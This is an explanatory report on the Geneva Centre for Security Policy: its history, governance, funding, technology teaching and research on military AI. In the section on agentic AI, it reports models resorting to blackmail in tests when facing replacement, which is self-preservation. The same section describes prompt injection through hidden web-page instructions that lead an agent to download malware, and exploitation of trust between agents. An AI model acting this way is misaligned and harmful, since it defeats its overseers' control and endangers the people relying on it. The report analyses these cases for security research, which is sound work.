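# The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Its Work on Emerging Technology and AI

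## What is the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, and who governs and pays for it?

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) is a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats, military officers and other officials, hosts unofficial talks between people whose governments are at odds, and publishes research on security. Switzerland set it up in 1995 and still provides most of its money. Its governing body, the Foundation Council, has representatives from the Canton of Geneva and 54 states, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Ukraine. The Centre is based in the Maison de la paix, a complex in Geneva that it shares with two sister foundations, one that works on clearing mines and one that works on the oversight of armies and police. The publications list in GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has ten themes, one of which is new technology, including AI.

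### From a training course to a foundation

The Centre traces its origin to 19 November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Versoix, just outside Geneva, to discuss slowing the nuclear arms race. According to GCSP's 2020 annual report, the summit exposed a shortage of national expertise in disarmament and international security. The Swiss government responded with SIPOLEX, a nine-month course for officials from Switzerland and abroad. Participants worked in a round-table format, so people from opposing camps got to know each other while learning the subject. Part of that course survives in the Centre's longest programme, the eight-month Leadership in International Security Course, which opened its 40th edition in October 2025. The foundation was only about thirty years old by then, so the count of yearly editions evidently starts before it existed.

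In 1995 Adolf Ogi, a member of the Federal Council (Switzerland's seven-member government), launched the plan to turn the course into an international foundation. Eleven states agreed to send a representative to its Council. A year earlier, in the "blue helmet" referendum, Swiss voters had refused to provide troops for UN peacekeeping. Training foreign officers and diplomats allowed a neutral country to contribute without sending soldiers, and GCSP's 2024 course catalogue describes the Centre's founding as a Swiss contribution to international burden sharing. When Switzerland joined the Partnership for Peace, through which NATO cooperates with states outside the alliance, in 1996, the Centre became its practical contribution to the programme. It remains a recognised Partnership for Peace training centre.

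For its first two decades the Centre was mainly a school. It added a course on new security issues in 2001, moved into the Maison de la paix in 2014, and from 2015 set up a fellowship programme and small thematic teams called clusters. In 2018 it added the Creative Spark, an incubator for peace projects. Since 2021 the management has emphasised diplomatic dialogue, research and policy advice more.

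### Courses, dialogues and publications

Education is still GCSP's largest line of work. The Centre counted 1,960 participants from more than 130 countries in 85 executive seminars and workshops in 2025, or about 23 per event. Only 70 of them took one of the three long courses in the advanced series. Many of the others took courses that the Centre builds for a particular client, such as leadership training for the World Health Organization's outbreak responders. GCSP's *Annual Report 2024* lists 926 course participants in 86 activities. Since the number of activities barely changed, the doubling in participants more likely reflects a change in who GCSP counts than a rise in attendance.

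The Centre had 12,521 alumni at the end of 2025. Its whole "community" of 14,930 also includes guest speakers, teaching staff, former fellows and former employees. About 53% of this network works for foreign governments and another 10% for the Swiss government. Slightly more than half of the network is in Europe.

The Centre's second line of work is dialogue, which diplomats divide into two "tracks". In Track 1, or official talks, representatives speak for their governments and can commit them. In Track 2, experts, retired officials and others meet unofficially, and nothing they agree is binding. This lets them test ideas that no minister could yet propose in public, then take them home to the people who negotiate. The Centre's Mediation and Peace Support department held 25 rounds of dialogue in 2025, with more than 300 participants from 30 countries. In one series, Armenian and Azerbaijani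 representatives discussed water, energy, disaster response and trade, and the organisers passed their ideas on to the official talks between the two countries. Other dialogues deal with the Arctic, outer space, and cyber security between China and Europe.

It is hard to establish how much such talks change, because the people who know are seldom free to say. In one fairly concrete case, participants in GCSP's 2024 dialogues on the war in Ukraine recommended that the United States and Russia remove "bilateral irritants", for instance by improving their diplomatic relations. In February 2025 US and Russian delegations met in Riyadh and agreed on a mechanism to deal with such irritants. GCSP sees the shared wording as a possible sign that its dialogues helped shape the discussion. This is thin evidence, because "irritants" is a stock word in US–Russian diplomacy and both governments had their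 own reasons to get their embassies working again.

The third line is research and policy advice. The Centre runs five publication series, from short "In Focus" notes to studies commissioned by partners, and held 15 public Geneva Security Debates in 2025. It lists about forty publications for that year, more than half of them from outside publishers. The lines of work overlap a good deal. For example, the toolkit of options for a ceasefire in Ukraine that the Centre published in early 2025 was both a piece of research and a document to give negotiators.

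### The Foundation Council and the director

Most states send their ambassador to the UN in Geneva to the Foundation Council, though a few, such as Germany and Austria, send a defence representative. The Council approves the audited accounts and the overall strategic direction. A smaller Steering Committee oversees operations and sets strategic guidelines, and its chair also presides over the Council. The executive director runs the Centre, appoints the senior staff and, with them, sets the annual budget and financial targets within those guidelines. Because the Council has more than fifty members and need only meet once a year, much of the practical power must lie with the director and the few people around the chair.

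Switzerland and France are strongly represented among those few. The Council's bureau has five members. The president, Jean-David Levitte, is a former French ambassador to the UN in New York and has held the post since at least January 2021. The other members are the French and Swiss ambassadors to the Conference on Disarmament; Tim Enderlin of the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), the Swiss foreign ministry, who is the Council's secretary; and Philippe Roch, who represents the Canton of Geneva.

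The Centre gives its number of members as both 54 and 55, but 54 is the better figure. Both numbers appear on GCSP's *About Us* page. The text of the 2025 annual report has 55, but the list in the same report contains 54 names, as does the current list in GCSP's *Foundation Council Members*. The missing state is Norway, which joined in 2006, was still listed at the end of 2024, and has since been left off without explanation.

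Russia is absent because the Council revoked its membership on 10 May 2022, on a Ukrainian motion, less than three months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia was almost certainly a founding member, since the *Annexes* to GCSP's 2021 annual report list it among exactly eleven states that joined in 1995. Under Article 9 of GCSP's statutes, removal requires two thirds of the members to be present and three quarters of those present to vote in favour. Thirty-seven members took part, which only just met the quorum. Thirty-one voted for removal, two voted against, two abstained and two cast no vote (GCSP, 2022). The decision holds "until further notice". Belarus, which let Russian forces invade from its territory, has kept its seat.

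On a web page last updated in March 2023, the Swiss FDFA still counted all five permanent members of the UN Security Council among the states on the Foundation Council, although this had been wrong for ten months. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States are members, but Russia is not.

The executive director is Thomas Greminger, a Swiss ambassador. From 2017 to 2020 he headed the secretariat of the OSCE, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. He succeeded Christian Dussey, also a Swiss ambassador, on 1 May 2021. Dussey probably took over in 2014, since the Centre dates its previous change of leadership to that year. Fred Tanner is another former director. Greminger's first term was four years, so it ended in spring 2025, but he was still in office in August 2026, when he gave an address that the Centre published (Greminger, 2026, in *Speech*). Ivan Ureta,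 who also directs executive education, has been his deputy since November 2025.

### Income, donors and the Swiss credit

The Centre's budget is modest and fairly steady. In 2025 it took in CHF 16.3 million and spent CHF 16.1 million, which left a small surplus after two years of small deficits.

| CHF million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | 15.4 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
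| Total income | 15.9 | 16.4 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Project spending | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| Administrative spending | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Total expenses | 16.1 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 17.6 |
| Result | −0.17 | −0.12 | +0.16 | 0.00 |

About a quarter of the annual funding comes from third parties. GCSP names seven member states that have made voluntary contributions in recent years: Austria, Canada, China, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its other funders include the United Nations, the European Union, the Saudi foreign ministry, the Gulf Research Center, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the Nestar Foundation and Germany's Robert Koch Institute. It also receives "substantial private donations". The annual report gives no amounts for any of the named funders.

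Almost all of the remaining three quarters, about CHF 12 million a year, comes from the Swiss Confederation. Every four years, Parliament sets a framework credit, which caps what the government may commit to all three Geneva centres combined over that period. The government submits a request, committees in both chambers examine it, and each chamber votes. For 2020–23 the ceiling was CHF 128 million. The Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss zu einem Rahmenkredit zur Weiterführung der Unterstützung der drei Genfer Zentren* (2019), the parliamentary decree for that period, is based on the Swiss laws on civilian peace promotion and development aid, so the money is legally foreign policy spending rather than a research grant.

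The current credit, for 2024–27, passed easily. The lower house's finance committee discussed trimming it because the federal budget was tight, but rejected the cut by 22 votes to 3, according to Flückiger (2025) in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a University of Bern chronicle of Swiss politics. The lower house then approved the credit by 156 votes to 23, with most of the opposition coming from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, and the upper house passed it unanimously in September 2023. The final amount was CHF 129.7 million, according to The Swiss Times' *Parliament Will Continue to Support Geneva Centers* (2023). The government sent its last two requests to parliament in December 2018 and December 2022. If it keeps to that schedule, the request for 2028–31 is due in December 2026.

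### How independent is it?

The Centre says it follows what it calls the Swiss principles of "independence, impartiality and inclusivity". The Swiss government also sees practical value in it. In *Address by Federal Councillor Martin Pfister at the anniversary celebration*, Pfister (2025), the defence minister, called the three Geneva centres "vital instruments for Swiss foreign and security policy". He said they train Swiss officers and diplomats and win goodwill and access for Swiss diplomacy. The foreign ministry states in *The Geneva Centres* (FDFA, 2026) that it promotes Switzerland's interests by giving the centres "strategic guidance", and that its Peace and Human Rights Division chairs an interdepartmental steering committee. That committee appears to be a Swiss government body, separate from the Centre's own Steering Committee. But the head of the division, Enderlin, is also secretary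 of the Centre's Foundation Council. The Centre lists the division under its older name. According to GCSP (2021), the ministry and the Foundation Council jointly appointed Greminger as director.

The Centre is therefore much more independent of any foreign government than of the Swiss government. Switzerland mostly wants it to be a host that both sides of a conflict will trust, so Switzerland benefits from the Centre's impartiality on subjects such as Armenia and Azerbaijan or the Arctic. Swiss interests could conflict with that impartiality in negotiations where Switzerland has a seat and a position of its own, as it does in arms control.

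Russia's removal is the harder case because the Centre runs dialogues on the war between Russia and Ukraine, and Ukraine, which moved to expel Russia from the governing body, still sits on it. The Centre's management did not campaign for the removal. When it announced the vote, it repeated its call to keep all channels open, and it has continued to work with Russians. Its 2024 list of associate fellows includes several, among them the foreign policy analyst Dmitri Trenin, and its staff presented their work on European security in both Moscow and Kyiv. Even so, the removal gave officials in Moscow an obvious reason to doubt the Centre's neutrality that they did not have before May 2022.

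Outside money brings a different pressure, because some partners commission projects and pay for all or part of them. GCSP writes that it works carefully "to ensure we meet all partners' and donors' priorities", a promise that is normal for a training provider but awkward for a research institute. Saudi Arabia, for example, is both a donor and a client, and in 2024 the Centre taught customised courses for its foreign and defence ministries. None of this is evidence that a funder has distorted a finding, but without amounts or a breakdown by project, nobody can check from the annual accounts who paid for which work. The parliamentary objections that Flückiger records were about the federal budget, not outside funding, and committee speakers praised the three centres for raising a larger share of their money from third parties.

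## How does the Centre study and teach emerging technology?

Five of the Centre's thematic clusters share most of its work on technology, as it has no single department for the subject. The clusters' subjects overlap, most of all on AI, but their methods have little in common.

| Cluster | Leading figure | Technology covered | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global and Emerging Risks | Jean-Marc Rickli | AI, synthetic biology, neuroscience, quantum computing, nanotechnology | Talks, interviews, policy papers, fellowships for scientists |
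| Transformative Technologies | Nayef Al-Rodhan | AI, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonic technology, human enhancement | Annual online course, outreach to policymakers |
| Neurophilosophy of Global Security | Nayef Al-Rodhan | Brain science as a guide to politics | Theory, teaching |
| Global Cyber and Security Policy | Gazmend Huskaj | Cyber operations, AI and quantum risks to networks | Training, briefings, dialogues, a student competition |
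| Security and Law | Tobias Vestner | AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations | Legal studies and advice |

### The clusters and where they overlap

Rickli's cluster has the widest remit. It starts from the distinction in GCSP's *Global and Emerging Risks* between a threat, where an actor has both the capability and the intention to do harm, and a risk, where either is missing. On this account, states faced clear threats during the Cold War and now face many more risks, because new technologies put strategic power within reach of small groups and even individuals. The cluster therefore wants security policy to shift from defence towards resilience, roughly the ability to absorb a shock and recover. The distinction explains why the cluster studies technologies long before anyone has used them as weapons, but it is less useful for deciding which ones to worry about, since almost any new technology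 counts as a risk to somebody.

Rickli has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford, and taught at King's College London and at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi before coming to Geneva. He represents the Centre in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action. GCSP's *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli* lists seven outside roles, including co-chair of a working group on emerging security challenges in the Partnership for Peace Consortium and non-resident fellow of TRENDS, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. Much of his cluster's output is public explanation. GCSP counts more than 50 presentations and more than 50 interviews for 2025, up from 37 and 21 in 2021.

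Al-Rodhan began as a neuroscientist and neurosurgeon and moved into international relations in the early 2000s. His central idea is "emotional amoral egoism", which GCSP's *Geopolitics and Global Futures Symposium* applies to both people and states. In an interview with Research Outreach, he sets these three traits of human nature against nine "dignity needs", including security, justice and innovation, and argues that a political system can succeed only if it guarantees all nine. The Centre presents the neurophilosophy cluster as a move "from speculation to science". This claim is too strong, because brain scans can show how a person responds to fear, but applying such findings to states is still political theory.

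Huskaj, who headed the cyber programme as of January 2026, used to direct intelligence on cyber issues in the Swedish Armed Forces and did his doctoral research on offensive cyber operations. His programme is the most practical of the five. It sends senior decision-makers a weekly briefing on public incidents and runs cyber crisis exercises. In 2025 it compared eight European cyber strategies and worked with the consultancy Deloitte on the security risks of quantum computers.

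The Security and Law cluster studies how existing law applies to new technology. Vestner previously worked on the law of armed conflict at the Swiss defence ministry and trained officers in it there, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Geneva Centre for Security Policy*. In 2025 the cluster published work on the legal review of AI systems for war and led a group of European and Chinese researchers who studied how to attribute cyber operations to states.

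The overlap is clearest in the Centre's work on autonomous weapons. In 2025 Rickli's team organised a workshop on them for Geneva's science and diplomacy week, and a member of the law cluster gave a keynote on autonomous systems at a European Defence Agency conference with more than 400 participants. A sixth team, Arms Control and Disarmament, invited the engineer Mary Cummings to discuss what people who put AI in weapons can learn from self-driving cars. Al-Rodhan's course also covers autonomous systems. An official who wanted the Centre's view on the subject could reasonably ask any of the four, but would get a personal view from each, since the Centre's standard disclaimer is that its experts speak only for themselves.

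The International Defence Innovation Project is a larger collaboration, in which the Centre works with the Swiss Armed Forces and Stanford University to study the causes and effects of military innovation. By the end of 2025, the project had a network of more than 80 academic, policy, legal and technical experts. It had also held a workshop, a symposium and a public debate, and the head of the Swiss military had joined a discussion about how armed forces can keep up with rapid change. So far, the achievements the Centre reports for the project are meetings and contacts. Outside this project, Rickli's cluster also advises the chief of the Swiss Armed Forces on digitalisation.

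### The Polymath Initiative

Rickli founded the Polymath Initiative in May 2021 to deal with "silo thinking", in which scientists develop a technology without much thought for policy and officials write policy that falls behind the science. GCSP's *The Polymath Initiative* describes the remedy as "translators" who can talk to both groups. The Centre looks for them among scientists, who need strong technical expertise in AI, cybersecurity, neurotechnology or synthetic biology and must be willing to explain their field to outsiders.

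The fellowship lasts two years, and fellows keep their regular jobs during it. In the first year, they attend and contribute to the Centre's workshops, events and courses, where they learn how diplomats and officers think about security. In the second year, they can write for the Centre's publication series. They have access to the Centre's experts and alumni throughout.

| Cohort | AI | Synthetic biology | Neurotechnology | Cybersecurity |
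|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–23 | Sandra Scott-Hayward, Queen's University Belfast | Kevin Esvelt, MIT | Ricardo Chavarriaga, Zürich University of Applied Sciences | – |
| 2023–25 | Barry O'Sullivan, University College Cork | Kate Adamala, University of Minnesota | Renaud Jolivet, Maastricht University | – |
| 2025–27 | Nicole Nichols, Palo Alto Networks | Alexandre Persat, EPFL (Lausanne) | Katherine Bassil, University Medical Center Utrecht | Fred Heiding, Menlo Park Intelligence |

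The initiative's list of fellows stops at 2025, so the last row is an inference from who holds the title now. The names come from GCSP's *Experts* and its profiles of *Dr Fred Heiding*, *Dr Alexandre Persat* and *Dr Katherine Bassil*.

The Didier and Martine Primat Foundation has paid for fellowships since the start. For 2025–27 it supports two, and the Long-Term Future Fund supports two more. That fund is part of EA Funds, a grant-maker from the effective altruism movement, and focuses on risks to humanity's long-term future, such as AI and engineered pandemics. The Centre describes the AI and cybersecurity fellowships as additions made possible by fundraising, so the fund probably pays for those two. The Centre does not say how much either donor gives, and it names neither among the funders in its general portfolio, *Building Peace Together*.

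The initiative's publication list does not clearly show what the fellowships have produced. Only about a third of the 43 items have a fellow among their authors. Rickli wrote or co-wrote many of the others, and ten date from 2018 to 2020, before the initiative existed. O'Sullivan does not appear on the list. Among the fellows who have contributed, Scott-Hayward wrote two analyses for the Centre, one on securing AI-based security systems and one on satellite networks, and Chavarriaga and Jolivet wrote on neurotechnology.

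The fellows don't always share the director's concerns. In October 2025 the French magazine *L'Express* ran a piece with Rickli about the nightmare scenario of an AI getting hold of a new pathogen. A year later Persat argued in the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* that fears about AI could distract people from the real danger of biological weapons. If the fellowship is meant to bring technical judgement into a policy institute, it should produce disagreements like this.

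### What did the fellowship add for Esvelt and Adamala?

The initiative's best-known work is on biological risk. In November 2022 the Centre published Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper about preparing for a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. Esvelt wants governments to delay misuse, detect outbreaks early and defend people against infection. He is also concerned about well-meant research. He argues in GCSP's *In focus* that scientists who credibly show that a virus could start a pandemic give thousands of people "the power to wield it as a weapon". This is awkward for policymakers because scientists normally publish their findings openly, and those who look for dangerous viruses are usually trying to prevent the next pandemic.

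Esvelt was already thinking about policy before he worked with the Centre. He is best known for inventing a form of gene drive, a technique that can spread an engineered change through a whole wild population. According to GCSP's *Dr Kevin M. Esvelt*, he and his colleagues chose to describe it publicly and call for safeguards before they tested it. According to the author's note to the 2022 paper, his laboratory and affiliated nonprofits were already working on early-warning systems and secure screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The fellowship gave him comments from Rickli on the draft and a publisher whose readers are diplomats and officers. The publisher is also based in Geneva, where states meet to discuss the Biological Weapons Convention. The fellowship led to a second paper, *Securing Civilization against Catastrophic Pandemics*, in October 2023.

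The Centre's contribution is harder to find in Adamala's case. In December 2024, midway through her fellowship, she was first author of an article in *Science* and a long technical report on mirror life. Mirror organisms, which do not yet exist, would be made from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. She and her co-authors feared that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and argued that nobody should create them unless strong evidence shows that they would be safe. The warning carried weight because it came from people who knew the science, some of whom had reason to want the research to go ahead. That authority could not have come from her fellowship, and the Centre published neither the article nor the report.

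Her later writing is closer to translation in the initiative's sense. In August 2025 she and Liyam Chitayat published an essay on the benefits and risks of the technology in *Foreign Affairs*, a magazine that officials read but most biologists don't. The fellowship may have helped her publish it, though she had co-written the *Science* article and would have had little trouble finding an editor anyway.

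Both cases suggest that the way the Centre chooses fellows makes the fellowship's effect hard to measure. It picks established scientists, some of whom already speak publicly about the dangers of their field. They produce good papers and panels, but they would probably have reached policymakers without the Centre. A technically strong researcher with no policy experience would be a better test of whether two years there can teach a scientist to explain their field to policymakers.

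### Courses on technology and AI

The Centre's dedicated technology courses are mostly short and online. The oldest is Al-Rodhan's annual course, which the annual report calls Transformative Technologies and the Future of Global Security and the Centre advertises as Transformative Technologies and Security. In 2025 it ran on 30 and 31 October. The standard fee for the 2026 edition was CHF 500, with discounts of 15% for early applicants and 20% for alumni, according to GCSP's *Transformative Technologies and Security 2026*.

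The syllabus covers the ethics of AI, autonomous systems and human enhancement, and technology's role in conflict, inequality and governance. Participants also work through future scenarios and moral dilemmas. The Centre aims the course at government officials, security and intelligence professionals, company strategists, journalists and NGO leaders. In two days, a course this broad can give such a mixed audience an overview and a vocabulary, but hardly the competence to assess a particular AI system. Al-Rodhan also runs an online symposium on AI, space warfare and brain science.

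Other courses deal with what happens when several technologies are combined. GCSP advertised *The Combinatorial Impact of Frontier Technologies 2025* as including case studies and strategic planning exercises in which participants consider how such combinations might affect their own organisations. Rickli's cluster has announced what looks like a successor, Converging Technologies, as a virtual course on 11 May 2027. Looking at the Edge, a course on geopolitical risk for people who work in risk management and foresight, teaches systems thinking and strategic analysis more than technology.

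The cyber programme's flagship is Cyber Security in International Security. In 2021 the Centre ran a four-week interactive digital course on cyber security, much longer than Al-Rodhan's course, and taught digital diplomacy and cyber security to 18 Swiss diplomats.

Gosia Loj, a former British chief negotiator on digital policy in the G7 and G20, is designing a course for leaders called Leadership in the Era of AI, about what AI means for decision-making and the running of institutions (GCSP's *Ms Gosia Loj*). Officials can also study new technologies in the long courses, such as the European Security Course, which covers them alongside migration and terrorism. The crisis management team uses AI in simulations that train people to make decisions under pressure.

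### The Geneva Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge

The Centre reaches students through the Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, a competition that it runs with the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. The name refers to the day after a cyber equivalent of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Teams play advisers to political leaders during a fictional cyber crisis that worsens with each round. Judges mark them on the quality of their policy advice, and the teams do no hacking or technical defence.

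In the competition's usual format, teams receive a first package of fictional intelligence and news reports some time before the event. They write a policy brief, then present their options in the qualifying round to judges, who question them. Semi-finalists receive a second package in the evening and have one night to revise their advice. Finalists get new information shortly before they present and must quickly decide which of their earlier recommendations still make sense. This last round is the closest to an adviser's real work, which is usually done with limited time and incomplete information.

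The 2025 edition had 27 teams from 16 countries, with about 150 competitors and coaches. The seventh edition, which the pandemic forced online in 2021, was only slightly smaller, with 24 teams, and a team from ETH Zurich won. The Centre published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so the 2026 figures will probably follow in spring 2027.

### What do participants learn?

There is very little evidence on how well the Centre's courses work. The Centre reports that participants in 2025 gave its first fully self-paced course, on the Arms Trade Treaty, 4.8 out of 5 for satisfaction. For Al-Rodhan's technology course, it prints two anonymous testimonials, one of which praises the organisation and "genuine human interaction". Participants can enjoy a course without learning much from it, and a provider naturally chooses the most favourable comments. The Centre reports no tests before and after a course,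 and no follow-up on whether graduates handled technology questions differently back at work.

The Centre's formal credentials do not fill the gap either. Participants in the 2025 technology course received a certificate if they completed every module to the satisfaction of the course director. The Centre also holds ISO 9001 certification, for which auditors examine how an organisation manages quality, not what its students know. The Leadership in International Security Course is a partial exception because it forms part of a master's programme run jointly with the University of Geneva, but technology is only one of its subjects. Outside judges assess performance in Cyber 9/12, though a winning team may have been good before it arrived. The Centre already keeps in touch with its alumni, so it would cost little to send graduates a short survey a year after each course, asking for one decision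 in which they had used what they learned.

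## What do the Centre's researchers argue about military AI and neurotechnology?

The Centre's researchers accept that AI is changing war, but they doubt it will decide wars by itself and think armies underestimate the new ways it can fail.

### AI agents on the battlefield

Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, distinguish autonomy from agency. A system has autonomy if it can act and decide by itself. It has agency to the extent that it can also pursue complex goals in complex surroundings, and adapt to change, with little supervision. AlphaGo had plenty of autonomy but little agency, because it chose its own moves but could only play the board game Go. Today's agents are built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Developers add software that lets the model take in data, use other programs and learn from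 the results, while humans still set the broad goals.

This definition makes agency a matter of degree, which describes the technology well but gives a lawyer or a procurement officer no threshold at which special rules should start. The vagueness also helps firms sell products as agentic when they are not. Rickli and Knappe cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of firms that claimed to sell agentic AI really did so.

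They sort the military uses by function and by how soon they expect them:

| | Analysis | Added force | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated since 2024 | Some capabilities in controlled settings | Partly autonomous cyber attacks | Malware that adapts its tactics a little |
| Plausible in one to three years | Better battlefield awareness, automated planning, wargames | Autonomous military coding, fully autonomous cyber attacks | Autonomous influence operations |
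| Speculative, more than three years away | – | Weapons that run whole missions alone, physical defence by agents, human–machine teams in combat | Fully adaptive malware, decentralised drone swarms, biological threats |

The table's first column puts enhanced decision support one to three years away, which looks cautious given an example Rickli and Knappe cite themselves. The US military reportedly selected targets in its war against Iran with Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that includes Anthropic's Claude model. The model proposed hundreds of targets in order of priority, and US forces struck around a thousand in the first 24 hours. Rickli and Knappe may be counting only systems with a good deal of agency.

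Much of the paper is about how AI agents can fail. Language models still invent facts, and when agents work in a chain, one agent's invention becomes the next one's input. Opponents can also plant instructions. For example, a reconnaissance agent browsing the web may open a page with hidden instructions to download malware. In one study of multi-agent systems, researchers compromised every system they tested by exploiting the trust between agents. Models have also misbehaved without an attacker. Some resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests when they faced replacement, and some chose a nuclear first strike in simulated international crises. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also warns that agents that behave well alone could cause trouble when they interact.

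The evidence varies in strength. Rickli and Knappe concede that the crisis simulations are simplified games. They also retell a story about a US Air Force drone killing its operator to protect its mission, and add that such scenarios may become more probable. The story turned out to be a thought experiment, so it can't support that prediction.

They mainly argue that an army can make an AI agent safer by limiting its access and monitoring it closely, but then loses much of the speed it wanted from the agent. They therefore advise armed forces to attack their own systems in tests before deployment, and governments to set purchasing conditions, define who may delegate what to a machine, and report incidents. These recommendations are sensible but don't specify how much autonomy is too much.

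Critics could object that Rickli and Knappe are too cautious about agentic warfare or too accepting of it. According to a Belfer Center article on military planning, if the United States adapts slowly, it will lose to an opponent whose agents plan faster. Rickli and Knappe reply that the first mover may be the first to suffer from the technology's weaknesses, and that speed is worthless to an army whose sensors the enemy controls. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* rejects the idea that agentic warfare is inevitable and calls it a choice that law and policy can constrain. Rickli and Knappe mention a ban on some uses as an option but think it unlikely, given great-power rivalry and the commercial value of the same technology.

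Their account of what agents can do quickly became dated. They cite an experiment in which the best agents finished only 25% of the tasks in a simulated company. They also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of programming task a model can complete doubles every seven months. If that trend continued, the length would have more than doubled between April and December 2026.

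The change is clearest in cyber attacks. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its agent against 17 organisations, and in November that Chinese actors had used agents to spy on about 30. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems on its own, but the Institute was unsure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Anthropic reported that the model had found and exploited weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser during internal tests. When Rickli and Knappe wrote, they knew of no real attack that agents had carried out entirely without human help. But after such quick progress in eight months, the early end of their one-to-three-year estimate looks more likely than the late end.

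### Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

Rickli made a more theoretical argument seven years earlier, in his chapter of SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019). Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, which is a state's ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines make this possible because an enemy can't find them all. Rickli worries that AI could locate them by combining data from many kinds of sensor, and that underwater drones could then follow them. The same methods could expose missiles on trucks. If a state believed that it could destroy all of its opponent's weapons at once, it would have a reason to strike first, and the opponent would have a reason to fire before it lost them.

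Deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other, so Rickli argues that falsely believing an adversary's AI can find submarines could be as destabilising as the real ability. He quotes Vladimir Putin's 2018 boast about fast, quiet underwater drones that nothing in the world could withstand. Rickli therefore advises nuclear powers to communicate clearly and accurately about what their AI can do.

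Rickli also sees a danger in the advice leaders receive. They have perhaps 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, and faster missiles could leave them even less time. An AI adviser could help them decide in time, but they couldn't trace how it reached its conclusion, and an enemy might have fed it forged data. He considers a fully automated launch unlikely because states want humans to make that decision. He thinks escalation through false information is far more likely.

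United Nations University's *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability* takes a calmer view. It acknowledges that some experts expect swarms of unmanned sensors to make missile submarines obsolete, but calls this "a very theoretical scenario for the foreseeable future", given the state of AI, sensors and power supplies. Rickli also says that the technology is immature, so the two disagree less about the hardware than they first appear to. The paper's assessment doesn't refute his point about misperception.

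Rickli's remedy, clear communication, is the weak part of his case. A state with poor AI has a reason to exaggerate its abilities, and one that could track submarines would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Rivals know this, so they would discount whatever either state announced. Clear communication would therefore need some form of verification, and software is much harder to inspect than a missile silo.

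In the chapter, Rickli predicted that unconventional actors would be the first to adopt weapons with machine learning, because traditional armies hate unpredictability. Islamic State adapted cheap drones early and killed up to 30 Iraqi soldiers in one week in Mosul by dropping grenades from them, but those drones didn't need machine learning. In the wars that the Centre has studied since, the best-documented users of military AI have been states.

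### What did Ukraine show?

Rickli and Mantellassi (2024) conclude in *The War in Ukraine* that technology can't determine the outcome of a war on its own. Ammunition, trained soldiers, armour and logistics still matter most. New tools help the side that fits them into its tactics, but only until the enemy adapts.

Rickli and Mantellassi accept that drones matter. Drones found an estimated 86% of the targets that Ukrainian forces identified, and an application called GIS Arta, which sends each target to the best-placed gun, cut the time from request to firing almost tenfold. But artillery caused over 70% of all casualties, and Ukraine was losing up to 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine's lead in drone strikes was also brief. In September 2023 it carried out about twice as many strikes as Russia with drones that pilots steer through a live video feed, but by early 2024 the two sides were level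 at about 1,000 a month. When Ukraine attacked prepared Russian lines in 2023, minefields, trenches and helicopters stopped it despite its ingenuity. Rickli and Mantellassi conclude that states would be unwise to cut spending on tanks and heavy artillery.

The Black Sea fits their thesis least well, because traditional mass counted for much less there than on land. Ukraine had no working navy, yet it reportedly destroyed 40% of Russia's naval tonnage in the Black Sea with missiles and cheap sea drones, and forced Russia to move part of its fleet.

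Rickli and Mantellassi endorsed the view that drones "cannot seize and hold terrain", but later fighting has weakened that claim. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that, for the first time in the war, unmanned ground vehicles and drones had taken an enemy position without soldiers. Rickli and Knappe report this and point out that humans were piloting the machines. Unmanned systems now appear able to seize terrain, but they may still be unable to hold it, since holding a position for a month is much harder than taking it.

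Cheap drones have also reached more valuable targets. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spider Web damaged dozens of Russian aircraft, including strategic bombers, at an estimated cost to Russia of $7 billion. Rickli and Knappe put the ratio of cost to damage between 1:50,000 and 1:100,000. That implies the operation cost $70,000 to $140,000, which could hardly cover more than the drones.

The evidence on autonomy is less clear. The 2024 paper repeated reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone had attacked targets with no human in the loop when jamming cut off its operator. Two years later, Rickli and Knappe wrote that nobody had documented a fully autonomous weapon that combines all autonomous functions. Both statements can be true, since a drone may pick its own target in the last minute of a flight that a human planned. Russian Lancet drones that reportedly struck Kyiv in March 2026 were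 equipped to swarm and to search without an operator, but Rickli and Knappe know of no attack in which a swarm coordinated itself.

The broader thesis has held up better. Lissner and Warden (2026), in *Ukraine and the New Way of War*, also see a mixture of traditional combat and new technology rather than a complete break with the past.

### Who checks a weapon that keeps changing?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty binds only the states that joined it, and lawyers disagree about whether customary international law requires the others to conduct such reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) takes up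 this question, among others. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of its own policy.

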